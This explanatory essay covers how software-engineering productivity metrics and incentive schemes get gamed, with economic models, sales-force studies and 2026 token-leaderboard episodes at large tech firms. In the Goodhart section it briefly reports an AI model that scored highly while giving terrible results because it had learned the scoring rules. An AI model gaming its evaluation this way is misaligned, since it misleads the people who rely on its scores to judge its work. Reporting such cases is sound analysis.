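Outcome metrics, such as complaints, outages and revenue, most closely reflect what the firm wants, but they arrive late and depend on several people. Microsoft uses a compromise called "Idea-to-Customer", the time from the first plans for a piece of work until customers have it. Houck and colleagues prefer it to the speed of pull requests because it includes delays before the first commit and after the merge. It is a thorough measure of delivery rather than the outcome metric they call it, because a team can quickly deliver something that nobody wants.

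People can manipulate true outcome metrics too, for example by recording an outage as "reduced performance" or hiding the complaints form. Agents have made this only a little easier, since most of these tricks don't involve writing code.

### One bug, four metrics

Suppose a booking site crashes for customers with an apostrophe in their surname, and two engineers each produce a working fix. One spends three hours tracing the crash to a single function and changes 10 lines by hand. The other gives the bug to a coding agent, which spends 20 minutes on it and returns 400 lines: a new module for cleaning up names, changes in nine places that now use it, and a set of tests.

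| Metric | Repair by hand | Repair by agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 10 | 400 |
| Merged pull requests | 1 | 1, or 4 if the engineer splits it |
| Tokens | 0 | 2 million |
| Customers still affected | 0 | 0 |

Customers would notice no difference between the two repairs, but the engineer with the agent looks 40 times as productive as the other engineer by lines of code, and at least as productive by pull requests. A company that rewards AI use would also prefer the agent's repair, while one that worries about its AI bill would prefer the other.

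None of the four metrics includes the reviewer's time. If a colleague can read 200 lines an hour, reviewing the handwritten repair takes 3 minutes and reviewing the agent's 400 lines takes 2 hours. Adding review time brings the total to 3 hours and 3 minutes by hand and 2 hours and 20 minutes with the agent. On these assumptions, the agent's repair takes about 40 minutes less, but that saving disappears if someone has to read the 400 lines again.

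That could happen soon. One of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed complained that agents avoid changing a program's existing structure and keep adding conditions and new utilities. But the tests might catch a later bug and save a day. Both the tests and the clutter add to the line count, so the manager would have to look at the code, or ask someone who has, to tell them apart.

### Four ways a proxy fails

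In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy can diverge from its goal, only one of which requires anyone to game the metric.

Regressional failure comes from chance. The number of changes an engineer merges depends partly on skill and partly on luck, such as which tasks came up. Suppose that luck accounts for half of the variation between engineers and that the average is 20 changes a quarter. If a manager promotes someone who merged 40, the best guess for that person's next quarter is about 30, because about half of the 20 changes above average were probably due to luck.

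Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds in the normal range does not hold outside it. Programmers divide code into named blocks called functions, and short functions are usually easier to read than long ones. But *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering* notes that too many functions can obscure how code and data flow through a program. A team that pushed for the shortest possible functions could end up with a program that is hard to follow because it is split into hundreds of them, even if each one is clear.

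In a causal failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. For example, Microsoft can partly predict new hires' coding output over two years from how quickly they reach their tenth pull request. If this is because capable people start faster, hurrying everyone else won't increase their output. One Microsoft organisation of about 4,000 developers tried something similar by giving new hires a trivial first pull request. They completed it 30% sooner and made 23% more pull requests over their first year than a control group.

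Houck and colleagues think it worked because a first pull request, however trivial, forces a newcomer to set up the tools and learn how the team works. They present it as a case where gaming a metric did good. They may well be right, but their evidence is another count of pull requests, which they describe elsewhere as a measure of activity rather than outcomes.

Adversarial failure involves someone with a different goal, such as an engineer who splits changes to get a promotion. AI models can produce similar failures. One interviewee told Lyu and colleagues about a model that scored highly but gave terrible results because it had learned the scoring rules. Another said public benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, stopped being a useful reference within about three months because developers deliberately optimised for them.

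Averaging a metric over a longer period reduces the effect of luck, a cap can keep it out of the extreme range, and an experiment can show whether raising it achieves anything. None of these will do much to stop an engineer who wants a promotion from gaming the metric. In that case, the stakes attached to the metric matter more.

### Combining several metrics

One response to all these failures is to use several metrics at once. SPACE, a framework that Nicole Forsgren and colleagues published in 2021, takes its name from five aspects of developers' work:

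- satisfaction, such as whether engineers would recommend their team;
- performance, such as whether the software is reliable;
- activity, such as the number of commits;
- communication, such as how quickly colleagues answer each other;
- efficiency, such as how often interruptions break up the day.

As Houck and colleagues summarise it, a company should cover at least three of the five dimensions, base at least one metric on engineers' reports of their own experience, and expect well-chosen metrics to conflict. The conflict is useful because if a team raises its number of commits by cancelling code review, its reliability figures should get worse.

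EngThrive is Microsoft's attempt to put this into practice, with data on tens of thousands of its developers. It has three main parts:

- Speed is mainly the Idea-to-Customer time.
- Ease is mainly the share of working time that developers can spend on creating something new, rather than on maintenance or administration.
- Quality is the number of completed pull requests per incident (a failure in a live service) and the time it takes to bring an incident under control.

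An improvement in one of these measures counts only if the others hold steady or improve. Microsoft also tracks "thriving", which includes developers' satisfaction and the number of "bad days" they have because of things like interruptions and failed builds. If the other figures improve while thriving declines, the company assumes something is wrong with the change it made.

In a 2020 experiment, one organisation gave all its developers two unplanned days off. Pull requests fell on those days, and a manager who watched only that number would have called the experiment a mistake. But the developers made up the missing pull requests within 14 days, and the relief from burnout lasted 14 weeks.

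Microsoft does not use EngThrive to evaluate or rank individual engineers, and its dashboards cover groups of at least five. Houck and colleagues argue that productivity depends on the system around a person as well as on the person, so nobody can measure it one engineer at a time. They may be right, but EngThrive doesn't help a manager decide which of eight engineers to promote. The account also comes from the people who built EngThrive and relies mostly on Microsoft's internal data.

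### Gaming several metrics at once

Using several metrics only helps if people can't improve them all with the same trick. Suppose an engineer has an agent split one change into ten small ones and releases each separately. Customers get the same product, but merged pull requests and deployment frequency go up. The change failure rate probably goes down, because the same failures are spread over more releases. EngThrive's pull requests per incident also improves. A team with 60 pull requests and 3 incidents would go from 20 to 40 by splitting every pull request in two, even with the same 3 incidents.

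Houck and colleagues expect people to game metrics and advise companies to choose ones that people can raise only by doing the right thing. Pull requests per incident is a weak choice by that standard, especially now that agents can produce pull requests so easily. A survey asking colleagues how much time they wasted on reviews would do more to expose this gaming than a fifth count from the same logs.

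Metrics that do conflict cause a different problem, because someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another. If a company adds them into a single score, engineers can work on whichever part is easiest to raise. Suppose a merged pull request earns 1 point and each point on a survey of colleagues earns 5. An engineer who annoys colleagues and drops 2 points on the survey can make up the loss with 10 extra pull requests, which an agent might write in an afternoon.

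Without a combined score, managers have to weigh the figures themselves and can emphasise whichever one supports what they already thought. EngThrive's rule that nothing may get worse avoids both problems, but it rules out some sensible choices. A new company might reasonably accept more failures for a month to find out whether anybody wants its product.

Before adopting a set of metrics, a manager could ask a few engineers how they would raise every metric in an afternoon without doing anything for a customer. If they can answer quickly, the manager should change the set or make sure that little depends on it.

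## Deciding how much pay or standing should depend on the number

In his 1975 essay *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr described an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay health claims accurately but judged them partly by the number of customer complaints. Customers complained when they were underpaid but usually not when they were overpaid, so the staff worked by the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr also described universities that hope for good teaching but promote people for their research. He put much of the blame on managers' fascination with objective measures and their habit of rewarding whatever is easiest to see.

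A company that rewards token use while hoping for better software fits Kerr's title well. But the essay is a collection of cases, and a manager who accepts its point still has to decide how large a reward is too large. That depends on incentive strength, which is how much a worker gains or loses when the metric changes by one unit. Hardly any engineers would split a change in two if each merged pull request earned them $1, but most would at least consider it for $500.

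### Paying for half of the job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The paper's model shows when the opponents are right. Rewards for a measured task tend to draw effort away from unmeasured ones, which economists call the multitask problem.

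A small version of the model, with invented numbers, needs three symbols:

- a1 is the effort an engineer puts into work that the metric counts, such as merging pull requests.
- a2 is the effort the engineer puts into work that the metric misses, such as design and helping colleagues.
- b is the bonus for each unit of a1.

Effort has a cost to the engineer, in tiredness and lost time:

cost = (a1² + a2²)/2 + a1·a2/2

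The squares mean that each extra unit of effort is harder than the one before. The last term means that doing more of one kind of work makes the other harder, as when an engineer who has spent the day on pull requests finds it harder to start on a design. The engineer also values each unit of either kind of work at 1, out of interest or pride, even without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so they put in some effort even on a fixed salary.

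The engineer therefore chooses a1 and a2 to make this as large as possible:

(1 + b)·a1 + a2 − cost

At the best choice, one more unit of effort brings the engineer exactly as much as it costs. For measured work, that means 1 + b = a1 + a2/2. For unmeasured work, it means 1 = a2 + a1/2. Solving the two equations together gives:

a1 = 2/3 + 4b/3

a2 = 2/3 − 2b/3

Every increase in the bonus raises measured effort and lowers unmeasured effort. If unmeasured work is worth three times as much to the firm as measured work, the firm's value is a1 + 3·a2.

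| Bonus (b) | Measured effort (a1) | Unmeasured effort (a2) | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

With a bonus of 1, the number on the manager's dashboard triples while the firm's value falls by a quarter, even though the engineer's total effort rises by half, from 1.33 to 2.00. The firm also has to raise total pay by 0.67 to keep the engineer as content as before. Without a bonus, the engineer's enjoyment of the work exceeds the burden of doing it by that amount, but with a bonus of 1 the two are equal.

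With these numbers, the best bonus is negative. Charging the engineer 0.5 for each unit of measured work would leave the firm and the engineer better off in total than paying no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula allows for negative bonuses, but they are hard to put into practice, because an engineer who had to pay for each pull request would just bundle several changes into one. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when people can lower a measure without losing anything, the best reward for it may be zero, even if the measure is perfectly accurate and the work is useful.

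All of this depends on the two tasks competing for effort. Without the last term in the cost, unmeasured effort stays at 1 whatever the bonus, and a bonus of 1 raises the firm's value from 4 to 5. The bonus does more good if the tasks help each other, as they might when an engineer who reviews a lot of code gets to know the system and writes better changes. In that case the last term is negative, and a bonus of 1 increases both kinds of effort and raises the firm's value from 8 to 11.33.

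In the cases in between, the effect of a bonus depends on k, the strength of the competition (the number in the last term of the cost, here 1/2), and w, the value of a unit of unmeasured work relative to measured work (here 3). As long as the engineer does some of both, a bonus lowers the firm's value whenever k times w is more than 1. Here it is 1.5. If unmeasured work were worth only 1.5 times as much as measured work, the product would be 0.75 and the bonus would help. A manager can't look up k or w, but can ask engineers what they would stop doing if they had to merge twice as many changes, and how much the firm would lose without that work.

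Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a job where the result is worthless without the unmeasured part and workers can freely shift effort between tasks. The best contract for such a job is a fixed wage. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and make homeowners miserable. Contracts for commercial buildings often do include one, because commercial buyers are better able to specify and check the quality of the work. Another plausible explanation, mentioned in a footnote, is that homeowners keep changing the design.

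### When the metric counts the wrong thing

A metric can also mislead by giving too much credit to something useless. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, a 1992 paper by the economist George Baker, models this problem with a worker who responds to a measure that doesn't track the firm's gains. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom's summary, the worker then misdirects effort, and the firm should use weaker incentives than the standard theory would suggest.

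Suppose an engineer can use AI in a useful way, such as having a coding agent repair a fault, or in an idle way, such as having it summarise the same files all night. Let u be the amount of useful use and i the amount of idle use. Each unit of useful use is worth 1 to the firm, and idle use is worth nothing. The metric, though, is tokens, and idle use burns more of them:

metric = u + 3i

Useful use, u, requires effort of u²/2 from the engineer, and idle use, i, requires i²/2. The firm pays s, the incentive strength, for each unit of the metric, so the engineer earns s·(u + 3i). The engineer maximizes pay minus effort by choosing u = s and i = 3s, so idle use is three times useful use at any incentive strength.

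To find the net value of the scheme, subtract the engineer's effort from the value of the useful work, since the firm has to compensate the engineer for that effort one way or another:

net value = u − u²/2 − i²/2 = s − s²/2 − 9s²/2 = s − 5s²

This is largest when a small increase in s no longer changes it, which happens when 1 − 10s = 0, so s = 0.1.

| Incentive strength (s) | Useful use | Idle use | Metric | Net value |
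|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | −4 |

Raising the strength from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the token count by ten and turns a small gain into a large loss. If the metric counted only useful token use, the firm could set the strength at 1 and get a net value of 0.5, compared with at most 0.05 under the distorted metric.

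A weak incentive is better than none here, partly because this engineer would otherwise never use the tool. Most engineers, though, have some reason of their own to use AI where it works. If the engineer already counts half of the firm's benefit as their own, the best incentive strength drops from 0.1 to 0.05, and the gain over having no incentive falls from 0.05 to about 0.01. That gain might not justify the time someone spends maintaining the dashboard.

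### Luck

Neither example has included luck, which is the traditional reason for keeping incentives weak. An engineer on a new product merges more changes than an equally good one who maintains an old, stable system. If pay depends on the count, the second engineer earns less because of the assignment. Most people want extra pay to accept an income that depends on luck.

In the simplest case that Holmstrom and Milgrom consider, with a single task, the best bonus is:

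b = 1/(1 + r·σ²)

The formula assumes that a unit of effort is worth 1 to the firm and that effort costs the worker half its square. Here r is how much the worker dislikes risk, and σ² is the variance of the measure, or how much luck spreads the results. With r = 1 and no luck, the best bonus is 1, so the worker receives the full value of the extra work. With the same r, the best bonus falls to 0.5 if the variance is 1 and to 0.2 if it is 4.

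When luck affects a bonus, engineers need extra pay to accept the risk, and that extra pay grows with the square of the bonus per pull request. Suppose luck typically moves an engineer's count by 10 pull requests in either direction. With a bonus of $100 per pull request, luck moves pay by $1,000. Doubling the bonus to $200 doubles that swing to $2,000, but the firm has to offer four times as much extra pay.

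By this formula, tokens look like an excellent metric, because engineers control their own token use almost completely. Baker's model implies the opposite, because that control also lets engineers raise the number without doing anything useful. A manager who considers only a metric's accuracy could therefore tie the most pay or standing to the one that is easiest to inflate.

### The same bonus after coding agents arrive

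By making output easier to produce, AI can make an old incentive much stronger even if the rate stays the same. In the earlier example of the engineer with two kinds of work, suppose the firm pays a modest bonus of 0.25 for each unit of the count. Before agents, a unit of effort added one unit to the count. The engineer chose a1 = 1 and a2 = 0.5, and the firm's value was 2.5.

Then the engineer gets a coding agent that can split and pad changes, so each unit of effort adds four to the count and earns a bonus of 1 instead of 0.25. The engineer moves to a1 = 2 and a2 = 0, and the count rises from 1 to 8. If the padding is worthless, the firm's value falls from 2.5 to 2.

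If the extra changes are as useful as the old ones, however, the firm's value rises from 2.5 to 8, and the bonus is worth much more than it costs. The GitHub figures, in which commits grew much more than releases, suggest that the actual value is somewhere in between. Agents could also weaken the competition between tasks, for example by writing code while the engineer works on a design. If k fell from 1/2 to 1/4, k times w would be 0.75 and the bonus would help again. But somebody still has to read the code, and if a colleague does it, the engineer collects the bonus without spending that time.

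The outcome in Baker's model worsens more predictably. If agents running overnight raise the weight of idle use in the metric from 3 to 10, the best incentive strength falls from 0.1 to about 0.01. A firm that leaves it at 0.1 goes from gaining 0.05 to losing about 0.4, plus the token bill, which the model leaves out.

In *The Incentive Reset*, Fahn and Gong (2026) warn of another problem, that workers may settle for passable work. A consulting analyst used to need days of research for a credible market report and can now produce a passable one with AI in an afternoon. When passable work takes so little effort, a firm can no longer use it to tell who is working hard. Fahn and Gong advise firms that want excellence to tie more pay to outcomes that AI can't replicate, and firms that need only adequate work to pay less for it.

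Their one-page opinion piece has no data, but it points to a real weakness in rewarding pull requests. The advice is hard to follow because the engineering outcomes that AI can't replicate are things like a sound decision about what to build, which nobody can count. Tying more pay to these outcomes means relying more on somebody's judgement, with the favouritism and leniency that led managers to use numbers.

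### What strong targets did to sales teams

Economists tested these ideas on salespeople long before companies tracked AI token use, because sales firms keep good records and often pay large sums for hitting a number. In 1998 Paul Oyer compared manufacturers' revenue across their financial years. If salespeople and executives are trying to reach annual targets, sales should rise just before the year ends and drop just after it. *Effort or timing* (Steenburgh, 2008) reproduces figures from Oyer's study, in which computer makers' sales rose by 5.3% and then fell by 6.4%, while office machine makers' sales rose by 4.3% and then fell by 4.4%. Since the rises and falls nearly cancelled out, the targets seemed to have mostly moved sales from one year to another. But Oyer couldn't see the contracts and had to assume that the rewards came at the end of the year.

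*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) uses internal data from a large seller of business software. The firm paid an accelerating commission, meaning the percentage rose as a salesperson sold more. The data cover 412 salespeople and close to 8,000 deals, averaging about $350,000 each, over seven years (Kwak, 2014, *The Cost of Comp Plans*).

Such a commission makes a salesperson's pay depend heavily on when a deal closes. Suppose the rate is 5% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 15% after that. A $350,000 deal earns the salesperson $17,500 in a slow quarter, but $52,500 in a quarter when they have already passed $1 million. To get the customer to sign in the better quarter, the salesperson might offer another 10% off and still earn $47,250. The firm would lose $35,000 on the price and pay almost $30,000 more in commission, for a deal it would have had anyway.

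Larkin found that salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close deals. The mispricing cost the firm 6 to 8% of its revenue. Kwak, who worked in the industry, notes that the commission may still have made people work hard enough to cover the loss. He suspects that firms keep these plans mainly because experienced salespeople would see any new plan as a pay cut.

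Managers with targets of their own can make the problem worse. A reader with 25 years in business software replied to Kwak that salespeople usually need permission for such large discounts, and blamed executives chasing quarterly numbers. Using data from 244 firms, Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, found that sales managers who were close to their own quota had a reason to keep poor performers and lower those employees' quotas. Benson estimates that this incentive explains 13 to 15% of such decisions. An engineering director whose own review depends on the department's AI use may likewise be reluctant to ask what the tokens were used for.

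The best evidence on the other side is Steenburgh's. He followed 2,570 salespeople at a large maker of office products from 1999 to 2001. About half of their pay came from incentives, including a cash bonus for reaching a quota in each of the first three quarters and another for the full year. When he averaged the results across each sales force and looked only at the end of the year, he found a pattern like Oyer's, with a small rise and a larger dip. When he added the quarterly bonuses to the analysis, the dip after the end of the year accounted for only 41% of the rise before it. When he tracked each person's distance from the quota, the share was about 10% and not statistically distinguishable from zero, which means most of the increase was real extra selling.

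Steenburgh thinks customers prevented the gaming. They bought when their budgets allowed, so a salesperson who tried to change the timing of a sale risked losing it. Salespeople also discussed prospective customers with their managers at least once a month, which would have made a delayed deal hard to hide. The two companies also had different commission plans, so Larkin's and Steenburgh's results don't contradict each other. A strong incentive seems to do less harm where other people limit the ways to game it.

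Engineers face fewer such limits. Splitting a change or leaving an agent running takes a few minutes and needs no agreement from anyone outside the firm. Engineers would probably respond more like the salespeople at Larkin's software firm than those at Steenburgh's company, although none of these studies involved engineers.

How a reward is structured matters as well as its size. If a firm pays $10,000 for merging 100 changes in a year, the hundredth change earns the full amount and any after it earn nothing. An engineer with 99 changes on 30 December has a very strong reason to find one more. An engineer with 40 has no reason to try, and the salespeople Steenburgh studied did seem to ease off when the quota was out of reach, although the drop was too small to be sure of. Paying the same amount for every change removes the reason to shift work between periods, but it doesn't stop engineers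 from neglecting design or padding the count.

### Stakes without a bonus

When promotions depend partly on how many pull requests an engineer merges, a company can create a stronger incentive per pull request than its managers would ever agree to pay directly. Suppose a promotion is worth $30,000 a year for five years, or $150,000 in all. If merging ten more pull requests would raise an engineer's chance of promotion from 20% to 25%, those ten are worth $7,500 to the engineer on average, or $750 each.

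Fear of dismissal works the same way. An engineer who expects to lose $100,000 if laid off, and thinks that moving up from the bottom of the token list would cut the risk from 5% to 2%, has an incentive worth $3,000 to leave an agent running overnight. The strength of the incentive depends on the engineer's beliefs about how the company chooses people for layoffs, which may be quite wrong. A vague statement from senior management about AI use can therefore create a stronger incentive than a small bonus with clear rules.

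Steenburgh's data contain a hint of how much these other rewards matter. Salespeople each brought in about $62,000 more revenue than usual near the end of the year, compared with $5,000 to $17,000 more at the end of an ordinary quarter. Yet the full-year bonus was slightly less than the three quarterly bonuses combined, so it was at most about three times the average quarterly bonus. A higher commission for beating the annual quota explains part of the gap. But promotions, raises and better assignments also depended partly on the annual quota and not on the quarterly ones.

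Small official penalties can also produce large reactions. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that required its office staff to use an AI assistant. A first miss brought only a formal warning, and repeated misses brought a fine of about 2% of monthly pay. Even so, queries per person clustered at the required level. People may have cared less about the money than about having a warning on their record.

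How a firm presents a reward can change behaviour even when the amount stays the same. Pierce's *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* describes an experiment at 294 car dealerships. Some received their sales bonuses in advance and had to return them if they missed their targets, while the rest received the same bonuses afterwards. Paying in advance lowered sales by about 5%, a loss of $45 million in revenue over four months, although many behavioural economists would have expected the threat of a loss to raise them. The researchers link the drop to stronger incentives for gaming. A company that gives every engineer an "AI bonus" in January and takes it back from low users in December may have the same problem.

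Visibility to peers is the hardest of these stakes to measure. Some engineers won't care where they appear on a department-wide chart, while others will work all weekend to avoid being last. The pressure may also weaken people's own interest in the work, which is fixed in both models. A manager who wants a weak incentive can at least show engineers only their own figures.

### Is a partial measure worse than none?

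Robert Austin takes a harder line than most economists in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996). *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2018) summarizes his argument that measuring employees always creates incentives, which go wrong if any important part of the work is unmeasured.

Austin starts with an employee whom nobody measures. This person usually wants to do good work and knows the customer's problem fairly well, so they divide their time sensibly, even if they don't work as hard as the firm would like. When the firm starts to reward one part of the job, the employee works harder on that part and spends less time on the rest. Results may improve for a while, but if the pressure continues, they can become worse than before the firm measured anything, even as the measure keeps rising. Rewarding every important part would avoid this,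 but in complicated work the firm can't measure them all at a reasonable cost.

A change to the earlier example shows both halves of Austin's pattern. The engineer is the same, but the firm now needs both kinds of work, so the work's value is a1 multiplied by a2. The software is worth nothing if either the design or the code is missing.

| Bonus (b) | Measured effort (a1) | Unmeasured effort (a2) | Value to the firm (a1 × a2) |
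|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

A bonus of 0.25 helps, a bonus of 0.5 makes no difference, and any larger bonus is worse than none. Austin is right that a partial measure can do more harm than no measure, but it doesn't always. Measured effort rises in every row, however, so on the manager's dashboard the last row would look like the team's best year yet.

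So there is a case for weak incentives, and Steenburgh's study of salespeople is evidence that even fairly strong ones can produce real effort. A firm could discuss the count as one topic in a yearly conversation, without tying a fixed amount of money to it. It could also stop rewarding the count above some modest level. That is enough to encourage an engineer who has never opened the tool, and it gives the others little reason to run it all night to raise their count.

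Another way to weaken an incentive is to reward the whole team. Some people work on both individual projects and team projects where nobody can tell who contributed what. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn against paying them for the individual projects, because they will shift their effort to those. Suppose a firm pays $80 for each merged change. If the money goes to the author, reviewing a colleague's change earns the reviewer nothing. If a team of eight shares it, each member gets $10 for any change the team merges, so helping a colleague finish one pays as much as finishing your own.

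Sharing the money also makes gaming less tempting. An engineer who splits one change into five gains $320 under the individual scheme and $40 under the team scheme. But if all eight engineers do it, the team merges 32 extra changes and each member gains $320.

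## Ranking engineers by AI use: the token leaderboards of 2026

In the first half of 2026, engineers at Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon could see how their own AI use compared with their colleagues'. The visible rewards were mostly badges, joke titles and a higher place on a list. Some engineers still gave the AI work they knew was useless, just to raise their token count.

### Why a ranking has no stopping point

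If a company asks for 20 queries a week, engineers can stop at 20, however much their colleagues use. But an engineer who wants to be in the top ten of a ranking has to use more than whoever is eleventh, and that amount rises whenever someone lower down tries to get in.

Suppose ten engineers each use 100 million tokens a month, and one of them doubles that to take first place. If the other nine then double theirs, all ten are level again, but the company pays for 2 billion tokens a month instead of 1 billion. Anyone who goes back to 100 million drops to last place, so even engineers who find the contest silly have a reason to keep their usage high.

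Engineers who only want to avoid attention can also push the numbers up. Suppose a team spends an average of $170 per person per month on AI, and everyone aims to spend 5% more than the previous month's average. After a year, the average is about $305, even if the work hasn't changed.

A ranking also puts more pressure on some people than on others. In a company of 85,000, a list of the top 250 users gives the person in 300th place a good reason to run another agent, but it gives little reason to the person in 60,000th place, who may never have tried the tool. If employees can look up each other's counts, people near the bottom may worry too.

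In most contests, tiredness eventually limits what people will do to win, but leaving an agent running overnight takes almost no effort.

### Meta's "Claudeonomics"

A Meta employee built the best-known leaderboard and named it "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's AI model Claude. It used company data to track more than 85,000 employees and listed the 250 who used the most tokens. According to Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Company-Wide Race* (2026), which relays a report by the technology news site The Information, employees could earn badges from bronze to emerald and titles such as "Token Legend" and "Session Immortal". Employees used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user alone used 281 billion.

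The Information published its report on 6 April 2026, and the leaderboard disappeared within two days. A notice in its place described it as "a fun way for people to look at tokens" and said it had closed because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Munis that the employee had chosen to take it down and that the company had not asked them to.

Gergely's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend*, an article in a newsletter for software engineers, reports instead that Meta itself abolished the leaderboard after a backlash on social media. It suggests that the company may have realised how much waste the leaderboard was causing. The two accounts agree on the timing, so the publicity is a likely cause, but neither establishes who made the decision.

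A few Meta engineers told Gergely that many developers were running an internal agent that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result. They said the people at the top of the list produced throwaway work, which colleagues could easily see from their prompts.

Two months later, in June, Meta was trying to curb its employees' AI use. It sent about 6,000 of them a memo warning of an "exponential increase" in use, according to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*. The company planned to track spending on a central dashboard and to introduce token budgets in 2027. Bosworth, the technology chief who had told people to keep spending without limit, wrote in a separate memo that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind".

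### Microsoft and Salesforce

Microsoft has had an internal token leaderboard since January 2026, meant to encourage people to experiment. Gergely reports that some of the company's most senior engineers were in the top five, although people at their level had generally written little code. Vice-presidents appeared in the top ten and top twenty despite spending much of their day in meetings. The ranking can't show whether agents let these people build things again or whether they found it easy to leave agents running during the meetings.

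One Microsoft engineer told Gergely about "tokenmaxxing" without any interest in reaching the top. The engineer was fairly new, worried about job security, and didn't want to look like someone who "uses too little AI". Microsoft's dashboards also showed the share of code written by AI. The engineer had three ways of raising the numbers:

- asking the AI questions that the internal documentation already answered, and waiting about ten times as long for the answer;
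- having the AI prototype a feature that the engineer never intended to work on, prompting it a few more times, and throwing the result away;
- always using the agent, even for work that would be much faster by hand, and then watching it fail.

By July, Microsoft had changed course too. The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* (2026) reports that executive vice-president Jay Parikh told staff that tokenmaxxing "is not what we are optimizing for". The company capped each division's AI spending and made a cheaper model the default. Many engineers had been spending a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a month.

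A Salesforce engineer told Gergely about a small program on company computers that showed each person's own AI spending, updated every 15 minutes, next to the minimum the company expected. In April 2026 the minimum was $100 a month on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. A separate website let people look up any colleague's spending. There were also upper limits of $250 and $170, but anyone could exceed them by pressing a button, and some departments had just removed them.

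Many engineers reportedly used the website to find the average and then spent slightly more than that. Some reached their target by asking the AI to build products unrelated to their jobs. A quota alone gives engineers no reason to spend more once they reach the $170 minimum, but they do have a reason if they can see their colleagues' figures and nobody wants to be below average.

Salesforce's managers had been looking at individual token counts for some time. *How Salesforce Engineering Operationalized AI Productivity at Scale*, by Wei, Shankar and Nimmagadda, says the company included these counts in its standard performance dashboards. More than 90% of engineers in six large divisions adopted the tools within three weeks. The post attributes this to curiosity and colleagues' example rather than enforcement, but it also says the company directed teams to use the tools. It treats rising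 token consumption as a sign that development had become faster, which is the kind of surrogation Choi and colleagues described.

The expected minimum was small compared with the company's total spending. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that Salesforce expected to spend $300 million on Anthropic's tokens in 2026. If 10,000 engineers each spent exactly $100 a month on Claude Code, they would spend $12 million a year, or 4% of that total. So people padding their use to reach the minimum probably affected the bill less than the heaviest users did.

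Madhav Thattai, who runs Salesforce's AI business, told Axios that he could raise his own token count with "endless loops with Claude Code that led to nothing" (*Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"*, 2026). He was promoting the Agentic Work Unit, Salesforce's alternative metric for its customers.

### Amazon's KiroRank

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. On 12 May the Financial Times reported that some employees were using MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating agents, to inflate their token counts. The newspaper's sources, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Employees Are 'Tokenmaxxing' Due To Pressure To Use AI Tools* (2026), said colleagues were automating unnecessary tasks, and one source blamed "so much pressure to use these tools".

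Amazon had told employees that it would not use the token statistics in performance evaluations, but several believed that managers were watching the numbers anyway. According to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026), one employee was told in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough, and responded by automating prompts unrelated to the job. The employee called maximising this system's output "the most fun I've had at work".

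The board that this employee climbed was KiroRank, which scored people on their use of Amazon's AI coding tools and awarded badges on their staff profiles. Amazon shut it down on 29 May, as Fortune (2026) reported, and gave several explanations:

- The internal announcement said that the board had done its job, because AI use was now widespread.
- Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff that its makers had "good intentions" but that it had created extra costs, and added, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."
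- A company spokesperson said that employees had built it as a test version and that it was never an approved tool.

All of these explanations could be true. Several employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost, and Treadwell's remarks largely support that suspicion. According to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, Amazon now tracks "normalized deployments", which are supposed to count only AI-generated code that proved useful.

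### What 60 trillion tokens cost

Gergely gives Meta's 30-day total as 60.2 trillion tokens and estimates that they would cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices. The calculation is simple:

60.2 million × $15 per million tokens = $903 million

The estimate's price of $15 per million tokens is too high. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the estimate, at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. The simple average of the two is $15, but that is the right price only if the model writes as much as it reads, and coding agents read far more. At JetBrains' ratio of about 400 tokens read for each token written, the average price is about $5.05 and the bill falls to $304 million.

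Agents resend their context at every step, so most of what they read is text they have just read. The provider can keep the processed text in a temporary store, called a cache, and charge a tenth of the usual price to reuse it. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, tracked one developer at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron who worked with Claude Code for 28 days. The developer used 15.3 billion tokens at an average price of $0.57 per million, and 99.3% of the text sent to the model came from the cache.

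| Assumption about the tokens | Average price per million | Cost of 60.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Half read, half written | $15.00 | $903 million |
| 400 read for each one written, no cache | $5.05 | $304 million |
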